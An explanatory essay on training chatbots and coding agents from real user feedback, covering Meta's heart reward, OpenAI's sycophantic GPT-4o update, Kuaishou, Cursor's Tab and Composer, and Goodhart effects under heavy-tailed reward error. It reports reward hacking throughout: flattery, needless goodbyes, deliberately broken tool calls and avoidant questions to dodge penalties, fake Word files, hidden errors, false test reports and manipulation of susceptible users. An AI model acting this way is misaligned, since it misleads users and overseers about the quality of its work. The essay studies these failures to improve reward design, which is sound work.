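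Meta describes the drop in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale with no natural zero. The helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores, *a* and *b*, into the chance that an annotator prefers the first response:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If the difference were the same on every prompt, a value of 0.07 would mean that annotators preferred the version without the heart reward 52% of the time, and a value of 0.25 would mean 56%. The loss is modest but real, and in return about one more message in 3,600 earned a heart.

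The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. The heart model distinguished poorly between accurate and inaccurate answers. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since few people put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

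### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The version with the largest heart weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. One reply that the heart model scored highly answered a user's hello by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the person a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot said goodbye in every reply. Both versions with a heart reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without one.

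A user who has got what they wanted thanks the chatbot, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user puts a heart on the goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the reward model learned that pattern without learning that the user's satisfaction explained both the farewell and the heart. This error became reward hacking once training reinforced farewells in chats that nobody wanted to end.

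The training set-up made the hack easier because each reward model scored only its own prompts. A needless goodbye in response to a heart prompt could therefore raise the heart score without lowering the helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest a future version that optimizes for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high.

Farewells can explain only a small part of the 28% gain, though. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add about 2% to the heart rate. Most of the gain presumably came from the warmer tone, of which "bye" was an easily counted sign. The tone itself is harder to judge, because a kind reply to a lonely person may be what that person needs or may be empty flattery.

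### Biases in the CharacterFlywheel signals

Another team at Meta considered a similar reward and decided against it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, which the team measured as *breadth*, the average share of days on which a user engaged during a one-week test, and *depth*, the average amount of activity among users who engaged.

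They trained models to predict five user signals: sending another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. Predictions of another message and of a thumbs-up agreed well with a reward model based on annotators' rankings. But the team found four biases in the user signals that a chatbot could exploit, and so concluded that the signals were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

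Two of the biases concern timing. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users tended to give the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed instead of the question, so the reward model scored long answers above useful questions. Users also rated most often at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes. The other Meta chatbot had learned to say goodbye from the same pattern.

Another bias comes from differences between kinds of conversation. Suppose users give thumbs-up in 90 of 100 ratings of romantic role-play, but in only 50 of 100 ratings of generated images. A reward model that used only the kind of conversation would score a liked message above a disliked one 74% of the time, counting ties as half, so it would look accurate without measuring the quality of the response. Han and colleagues' figure of 85% may partly reflect this shortcut, since the hearts in their data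 also clustered in certain kinds of chat.

The remaining bias is that the reward models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns, so they gave a response credit for a conversation that was already going well.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the predicted thumbs-up and continuation only as extra scores when choosing responses to use as training examples. User reactions still influence the chatbot, but less strongly, because other scores also affect the choice and the team rebuilds the set of examples for each new version.

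### Version 12 and its reward model

The reward model behind version 12, the team's clearest failure, had learned from annotators' rankings of which response was more engaging, not from users' thumbs or hearts, so version 12 doesn't show that user feedback failed. Nie and colleagues don't report whether version 12's reward also included predicted user signals.

On prompts from real users, this reward model rated version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time. But in the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably.

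| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Afterwards the team set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate and reported that later versions stayed below it. Their own figures don't fit this rule well, since versions 11 and 14 were among the most successful and reached 66.5% and 68.1% on user prompts. Version 12 stands out more for its poor result on internal prompts, which came from staff and contractors testing the characters. A gap between the two win rates therefore looks like a better warning than a high win rate alone, though a single failure is weak evidence for either rule. The fall in depth was also barely statistically significant,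 with an interval from −5.6% to −0.2%.

A separate experiment shows that a habit can grow during training even if the reward doesn't favour it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversation history, because a language model tends to copy the style of earlier turns.

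### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that had a related fault and reached a far larger audience. GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

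On 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account three days later added that the update had introduced a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small weight on predicted thumbs-up can be enough to make a chatbot more flattering. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs-up counts for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.72. At 20%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72. Training then pushes the chatbot towards flattery wherever the scores look like this, even though the frank answer scores higher on the primary reward, which makes up 80% of the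 total.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem, because the same update also changed how the model used memory of past chats and added fresher training data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the effects of these changes.

Before the launch, OpenAI had run an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of responses, and patterns of use, all closely related to the signal just added to the reward. If training teaches a chatbot to win approval through flattery, a test that counts approval will record an improvement. The company's other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

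Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted its metrics over their impressions, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good.

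Paid annotators would not necessarily have prevented the flattery. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking that also arises in ordinary training on human preferences. Reward models learn to favour responses that mirror the user's views, and reinforcement learning then amplifies the agreement. The survey reports more sycophancy in larger models, which it attributes to their being better at inferring what a user already believes. OpenAI's primary reward may therefore have been a weaker safeguard than the company's account suggests, though it had apparently kept earlier versions tolerable.

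### User feedback at OpenAI after the rollback

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) announced that the company was still using user feedback but had changed how it did so, and that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI would judge ChatGPT by whether people had done what they came to do, rather than by clicks or time spent. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as evidence that they find the product useful. But a person may also return every day because they have come to depend on the chatbot for company, and a count of return visits cannot distinguish dependence from usefulness.

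By the end of that year, OpenAI wanted to rely more on these signals. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a memo in which Altman, the chief executive, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the report, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the rise in daily users as a "'wow' bump".

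According to other passages of the *Journal* report, which ziyunli quotes in a post of the same title, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it showed little improvement in internal tests of science or reasoning, and some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using the signals anyway because GPT-4o was popular.

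This pattern resembles Meta's results, in which heart reactions rose without an increase in helpfulness. It also shows why a company might accept that trade-off, since more daily users are worth money and the company may count them as part of the target, whether or not users would agree.

### Who responds and what silence means

Users gave a heart to one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues labelled all the others as 0, so an excellent answer that got no heart has the same label as a wrong one.

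Missing ratings, like the days when users leave a wristband off, are rarely random. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007), compared two sets of ratings from a Yahoo music service. People gave much higher ratings to songs they had chosen to rate than to songs the researchers had picked at random. The voluntary ratings therefore overstated how much people liked music in general.

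The larger danger with a chatbot is that some groups give feedback far more often than others. Suppose 90% of messages come from people with practical questions and 10% from people who want company. When satisfied, people in the first group give a heart to one message in 2,000, and people in the second group give one to one message in 100. An update then makes the chatbot warmer and less precise.

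| Per million messages | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory replies to practical questions | 720,000 of 900,000 | 540,000 of 900,000 |
| Satisfactory replies to people who want company | 50,000 of 100,000 | 80,000 of 100,000 |
| All satisfactory replies | 770,000 | 620,000 |
| Hearts | 860 | 1,070 |

Hearts rise by 24% while the number of satisfactory replies falls by about a fifth. The update would score higher in an A/B test that counted hearts, and a bigger test would increase confidence in that result.

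Han and colleagues tested whether it matters that users normally rate one response on its own, whereas annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. They took a public set of paired comparisons and kept one response from each pair, chosen at random. A reward model trained on the single responses was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. Because the selection was random, the test does not cover users who decide for themselves what to rate.

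User behaviour, unlike ratings, provides a signal for every message, but the signal is ambiguous. A user may send another message because they enjoy the conversation or because the last answer failed, and may leave because the chatbot solved the problem or because they gave up. OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The two Meta teams' signals favour opposite behaviour, since rewarding hearts taught a chatbot to end conversations, and rewarding further messages would teach it to prolong them. Coding agents have a somewhat clearer signal, because a user either keeps the code or deletes it.

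### Choices that people do not endorse

Even complete records of what people choose would not show what they would want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this gap by dividing a user into an impulsive part, which decides whether to consume one more item, and a reflective part, which cares whether the time was well spent. In the model, the platform observes only how much the user consumed.

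In a simple version of the model, the reflective part has had enough, but after each item the impulsive part carries on with probability *p*. The expected number of extra items is

p / (1 − p)

If *p* is 50%, the user consumes one unwanted item on average. If the platform finds content that raises *p* to 90%, the average rises to nine. Engagement increases sharply and the user is worse off. Better content could raise engagement just as much by giving the reflective part a reason to stay, so the designer can't tell from engagement data alone which has happened.

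Return visits carry some extra information in this model because the reflective part decides whether to open the app at all. Someone who knows they will lose an evening to it may stay away. This partly supports OpenAI's interest in whether people come back, as long as returning is a considered decision and not another impulse.

Research on social media provides evidence that the gap exists in practice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), asked Twitter users about posts that the site's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them and about the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest posts. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts and said these posts made them feel worse about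 their political opponents.

Across all subjects, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the result is not a simple case against engagement. Asking people what they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but users may also have seen less from people they disagreed with.

A chatbot could widen the gap further than a news feed can, because it composes each reply for one person instead of choosing among existing posts. In experiments with simulated users, chatbots trained on user approval learned to manipulate the users most susceptible to manipulation.

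### Direct signals at Kuaishou

The best argument for using user behaviour directly as a reward comes from video recommendation at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with about 400 million daily users. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou engineers, argues that a reward taken straight from what users do is harder to hack than one from a reward model. Training can exploit a reward model's mistakes, and using recorded behaviour as the reward avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reward model.

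The Kuaishou reward is based on how long a person plays a video. Raw playing time would favour long videos, so the system compares each video with others of similar length in the same user's history:

q = (similar-length videos that the user played for no longer than this one) / (all similar-length videos in the user's history)

If a user has watched 20 videos about a minute long and played 17 of them for no longer than the new one, *q* is 0.85. Videos in the top quarter of each training batch earn +1, any video the user marks with "dislike" earns −1, and the rest are not used in training.

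The engineers compared this reward with a reward model that combined several objectives. The table gives the changes on the main app relative to their previous system.

| Measure | Reward model | User signals |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

User signals did slightly better than the reward model on time spent, which Kuaishou considers the most important measure, and much worse on likes, comments and forwards. The pattern was the same on the company's lighter app, where time spent rose 0.213% with user signals and 0.163% with the reward model. The report gives no margins of error, so the small advantage in time spent may be chance. The engineers explain the results by saying that each reward improved what it measured. The user-signal reward came mainly from playing time, while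 the reward model also took account of likes and comments.

The report asserts resistance to hacking but has no experiment that tests it. The evidence from the two Meta projects is mixed. In version 12 of CharacterFlywheel, the reward model's scores rose while real engagement fell, and a reward based on real engagement would have registered the fall. But the chatbot that overused "bye" got 28% more hearts from real people, so the problem wasn't only an error in the reward model, and training on the hearts themselves could have taught the chatbot the same habit.

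Users can also give direct signals only about things they have already seen. When Kuaishou trained its system solely on videos that an older recommender had shown, comments fell by 5%. When it added videos that the new system had chosen, comments rose by 6.4%. So the system learned best by trying its own choices on users. A bad video usually wastes only a few seconds, but a chatbot that learned this way would have to give people bad advice before it could be penalised for it. It would also need far more attempts than a video recommender, because it would get one heart per thousand messages, while the recommender gets a playing time for every video.

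Kuaishou also found that when its new system handled all the requests in a test group, people spent more time in the app, but views of newly posted videos without an audience fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on the lighter one. The reward measured how long each viewer watched but not whether new creators could find viewers.

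## Accepted edits and follow-up messages as rewards for working agents

A programmer has to put a coding agent's edit into a working program, so what they do with it is better evidence of its quality than a chatbot user's reaction. They may keep, rewrite or delete the edit, and they may send a complaint. Whether the program runs and passes its tests is also evidence, and none of these signals require the user to give a rating.

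### Cursor Tab and when to show nothing

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and they can accept the prediction by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Often nobody could predict the next edit from the code, and a wrong guess is distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

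In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance. A designer who wants a different threshold *t* can set the two rewards to 1 − *t* and −*t*.

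The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size. Otherwise, a model could earn more by splitting up its suggestions, because ten accepted one-line suggestions would earn 7.5 instead of the 0.75 for one accepted ten-line suggestion.

The training method needs data from the version it is adjusting, so Cursor sends each new version to users, records which suggestions they accept, and trains again. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

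### Kept code and dismissed suggestions

A programmer may press Tab to accept a suggestion because fixing it is quicker than writing from scratch, and then change half of it. *Echo*, from Tencent Cloud, instead uses the code that the programmer finally leaves in place. When the system makes a suggestion, it records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, the system treats whatever is now between the two parts as the correct completion. A language model trims this code to the length of one suggestion, and the completion model is trained to produce the trimmed version directly. This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the finished code is used as an example to copy, not as a score. In production, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

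*Echo* calls the final code "irrefutable ground truth", which is too strong. A programmer may leave a section before testing it and repair it the next day. If they accepted a faulty suggestion without reading it, the model is then trained on its own mistake.

GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, takes its reward from a language model rather than from user behaviour. The language model grades each suggestion as good or bad, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft. The teams use acceptances, dismissals and retained characters only to compare versions in A/B tests, so training does not directly optimise the measures they use to judge the model. Dismissals per user fell by 10.06% with one new model, which was released together with changes to the editor, but the fall was not statistically significant after correction for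 the number of comparisons.

In another test, the teams did not change the model but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again. Dismissals per user fell by 22.40%. Dismissals depend on the editor as well as the model, so basing a reward on them could credit the model for a change in the display.

### The five-hour loop behind Composer

Cursor's Composer model does longer jobs than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code in response to a written request. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer well but not the user. In 2026 Cursor began training Composer on its real users too, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

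Each round starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. Software in the editor turns what users did into reward signals, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Cursor then runs coding tests on the new version and releases it if it is not noticeably worse. The round takes about five hours.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a baseline of 80 edits kept per 100 would rise to about 82. Cursor gives no margins of error. Faster responses may also have pleased users, so fewer dissatisfied follow-ups need not mean better code. Because the reward also comes from user responses, the test may miss the same problems as the reward, as OpenAI's A/B tests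 did with flattery.

### Broken tool calls

Composer works by issuing *tool calls*, short commands that open a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because the discarded failures didn't count against it.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* earns 2p − 1 on average by trying. A discarded example doesn't affect training, so it counts as a reward of 0.

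| Chance of success | Trying the task | Broken call, before the fix | Broken call, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Before the fix, a broken call was the better choice whenever the agent had less than a 50% chance of completing the task. Training didn't reward broken calls, but it penalised failed attempts, so broken calls became more common as failed attempts became less likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples, which makes trying the better choice whenever success is possible. The fault resembles the one with the wristband that users took off, because in both cases the agent's behaviour determined which data went missing.

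### Clarifying questions

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, so Cursor could not penalise them all. Cursor changed the reward to stop the number of edits from falling but has not published the new rule.

One possible rule would give a question the reward of the edit that eventually follows it, minus 0.1 for the user's time. In the table, a kept edit has a reward of 1 and a rejected edit has a reward of −1.

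| Request | Editing at once | Asking, before the fix | Asking, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy: 90% success either way | +0.8 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Clear but hard: 40% success either way | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Ambiguous: 40% at once, 80% after asking | −0.2 | 0 | +0.5 |

Under the old rule, the agent asks about both the hard request and the ambiguous one, although an answer helps only with the ambiguous one. The new rule limits its questions to the ambiguous request. However, the agent could still avoid the hard task by asking a question that makes the user give up, because it would lose just 0.1 instead of the 0.2 it loses by trying. To prevent this, the designer would also have to count abandoned requests as failures.

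Composer's real incentive was worse than the table suggests. In the table, editing becomes the better choice again once the odds are better than even. Jackson and colleagues found that the incentive against editing never reversed, and that editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. That could happen if, for instance, the reward penalised bad edits but gave little credit for good ones.

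### Do users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users object when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that engineers can use to fix the reward.

An experiment with simulated users supports part of this. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to produce office documents and had a language model play the user. Some agents saved plain text with a Word file extension. The simulated user read the text and gave partial credit, whereas a real user would have noticed the problem when trying to open the file. Training made the trick more common until the researchers set the reward for invalid files to zero.

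But a user's annoyance can correct the agent only if it affects the reward. Anyone whose task ended in a broken tool call presumably noticed, but Cursor's software discarded the example. Users could also see the needless questions, but the reward did not account for them. Cursor caught the questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it does not say that user complaints exposed either hack. Jackson and colleagues correctly add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, but reward hacking arises where the reward fails to capture what they want.

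Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so a fault that appears a week later can't affect the reward.

| Behaviour | Would the user notice within an hour? | Likely effect on a reward for kept edits and few complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a file that won't open | Yes | Lowers it |
| Failing a task after a broken tool call | Yes | Lowers it only if the example stays in the data |
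| Asking a needless question | Sometimes, though one question can look like care | Little |
| Hiding an error message without fixing the error | Rarely | Raises it |
| Falsely reporting that the tests passed | Only by running them again | Raises it |
| Leaving a security hole in working code | Rarely | Raises it, since the edit stays |

Suppose a quick patch that hides an error is still in place after an hour 95% of the time, while a proper repair, which changes more files, is still in place 85% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a kept edit and −1 for a rejected one, the patch averages 0.9 and the repair 0.7. Training would favour the patch even if half of these patches failed a month later.

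Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes subtler hacks from simulated training. In some tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. It once recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools. No users were involved in this training, but users would have little reason to complain about a workaround that produces working code.

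Cursor's argument therefore holds for failures that appear quickly, are visible to users and get recorded. Even then, users report the bug only after the hack has reached them, and a five-hour release cycle delivers both fixes and new faults sooner.

### Turning replies and tool results into scores

It is easy to record whether a user keeps an agent's edit, but many tasks don't produce one. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) uses whatever happens after the agent acts, such as the user's reply, a program's output or a change on the screen. The system is built around OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer.

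A second language model, the judge, reads the agent's action and what followed, then gives a score of 1, −1 or 0. Thanks, a move to the next step or a tool result without errors scores 1. An error, a repeated request or a correction scores −1, and an unclear reaction scores 0. The judge can score the same action several times, and the most common score is then used.

A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" also contains a correction, which a single number would lose, so the judge writes a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the same model would be to choose each word of the response it gave. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards these, so that next time it should check the file without being told. Hints carry more information than scores but are available less often.

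The judge's rules make it easy to misread signals. The judge is instructed to treat every change request as negative feedback, but a user who likes a draft may ask for a change because the draft gave them a new idea. A user who moves on may have overlooked a mistake. Tool results are ambiguous too, since a command that deletes the wrong folder can finish without an error. Like the chatbots trained on user reactions, an agent trained this way could learn to avoid complaints without doing better work.

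Wang and colleagues tested the personal assistant on three users simulated by a language model: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all working on school mathematics. The student disliked answers with bold text or numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". They counted training as successful once the agent's first response met the user's preference in three consecutive sessions.

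| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Written memory (Mem0), no change to the weights | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints worked best with a shared model. With separate models, it did almost no better than a memory system that stores notes about the user. The preferences were also easy to satisfy superficially. Before training, one comment only stated the correct answer of 189 hours. After training, it became several paragraphs of praise, including praise for the precision of converting days to hours. The new comment met the teacher's test for warmth, but a real teacher might have found it excessive.

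Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could corrupt a model that learns directly from its users. The weights may also absorb private information, which would make the model a target for attackers.

### Feedback that comes once, late or not at all

As agents take on longer jobs, users check on them less often. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer's users to return only every few hours, when they can judge a finished result. Each judgement will then be clearer but cover far more actions. One failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so the reward provides little information about which step to change. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added hints at the faulty step, much as OpenClaw-RL does. When the model called a tool that did not exist, the hint listed the available tools, and training adjusted the model's behaviour for that turn only.

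In everyday work a user also judges only one attempt at each task, which shows whether that attempt was good but not what a better one would look like. Tan and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the files before the agent started. After the simulated user scored and commented on the first attempt, the agent made seven more, each on a separate copy. A frozen version of the original model turned the feedback into a list of criteria and scored the new attempts against them. Training then favoured the better attempts.

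| Training | Score out of 100 on 200 new research tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.3 |
| One attempt per task, scored by the simulated user | 37.0 |
| The same, with twice as many updates | 38.4 |
| Seven extra attempts, criteria written without user feedback | 37.4 |
| Seven extra attempts, criteria based on user feedback | 41.2 |

User feedback improved the criteria, but the version that never used it still achieved about four-fifths of the total gain. This helps explain why bad feedback did little damage. In a shorter test, the agent scored 28.2 without feedback and 29.0 when the comments were misleading on 80% of tasks. The numerical scores stayed accurate in that test, so it doesn't show what would happen if users' ratings were also wrong.

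A reward for success has nothing to reinforce when no verdict comes or nearly every attempt fails. In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) train the agent overnight on the day's records. A stronger model rewrites each attempt and runs the corrected steps in a reset environment, so that the tool results are real. The agent first learns to imitate the versions that pass a set of checks. Then the stronger model replaces the earliest faulty step in each new attempt, and the agent finishes the task from there. Reinforcement learning compares the original attempt with the repaired one.

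On a four-day test with simulated services and one invented user, a small model trained this way scored 40.8, compared with 21.8 for OpenClaw-RL. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the OpenClaw-RL version used scores from tool results and left out the hints. The reward in the overnight training is also another model's judgement of whether the task succeeded. That judgement is based on recorded tool results but not on any verdict from the user, so the reward is only partly grounded.

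An agent that offers help unasked gets no reaction when it stays silent. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built a desktop assistant called Coco that watches the screen and decides when to step in. The user's response counts as 1 if they engage with its help and 0 if they reject it. The researchers recognised that if Coco learned from these signals alone, it could come to step in less and less, much as Composer learned to edit less. Coco therefore also searches its records for times when it stayed silent and the user soon got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and it treats those silences as mistakes.

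Unlike OpenClaw-RL and the overnight method, Coco has been tried on real people. Ten participants used it for a week, during which it adapted by rewriting its own instructions while its weights stayed the same. Shao and colleagues measured its timing with

score = 2H / (2H + U + M)

where H is the number of suggestions that got a thumbs-up, U the number that users rejected or dismissed unread, and M the number of times they asked for help while Coco was silent. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten participants had started at zero because Coco offered them nothing useful on the first day.

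The study had no comparison group, and the score can rise when a user gives up asking for help, even if the suggestions are no better. With two helpful suggestions, four unwanted ones and four requests for help, the score is 4 / 12, or 0.33. Without the requests, it is 4 / 8, or 0.5.

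## Why a proxy that tracks the goal stops tracking it under optimisation

A measure can agree closely with the target across ordinary behaviour and still mislead an agent trained to raise it. Training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, and the highest scores come partly from real success and partly from errors in the measure. The harm depends largely on how big the rare errors are and how far training moves the agent from ordinary behaviour.

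### Choosing the highest reading

Suppose a designer tries 100 versions of a health coach, measures each one and keeps the version with the highest reading. Each reading is

X = T + E

where T is the version's true value and E is the measurement error. Assume that T and E are independent and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Variances of independent quantities add, so X has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest reading averages √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55.

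To find how much of that reading is real, the designer needs the average true value behind a reading of x. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero is

average T given X = x: x · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winning version's true value averages about 1.77, half its measured value. With an error-free measure, the designer would have found a version with a true value of 2.51. The error therefore reduces the gain by 0.74, or 29%.

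Trying more versions still helps. The best of 10,000 has an average reading of 5.45 and an average true value of 2.72. Under these assumptions, the average true value always rises with the reading, so this kind of noise wastes effort but never makes further search harmful.

### Rare, very large errors

Suppose the measure is exact except for a glitch that affects one version in 1,000 and adds at least 10 to the reading. Half of all glitches add more than 20, a quarter add more than 40, and the share keeps halving each time the amount doubles, with no upper limit.

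| Versions tried | True value of the winner, no error | With normal error | With rare glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | about 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 0 |

When the search covers 100 versions, the measure with glitches works better than the noisy one, because probably none of the versions has a glitch. Among 10,000 versions, about ten have glitches, and the search picks the one with the largest glitch whatever its true value, so the designer would do just as well picking at random. Checking the measure on a few dozen ordinary cases would not reveal this problem.

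An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the pattern in the last column is general. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, the average true value of options that score above a threshold returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

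They also examined a common safeguard. Developers often limit the *KL divergence* between the trained model and the model they started with. It measures how far the probabilities of different outputs have moved:

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P is the new model's probability of output x and Q the original's. With heavy-tailed error this limit can fail. Suppose the original model has a chance of 1/x² of a reading above x, so readings above 1,000 turn up once in a million tries. A new model that produces them once in 1,000 tries raises its average reading by more than 1, at a divergence below 0.01. Producing readings above a million once in a million tries also raises the average by more than 1, and the divergence falls to about 0.00001. If such readings are almost all error, the average reading can grow as large as anyone likes while the model stays close to the original and does no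 better work.

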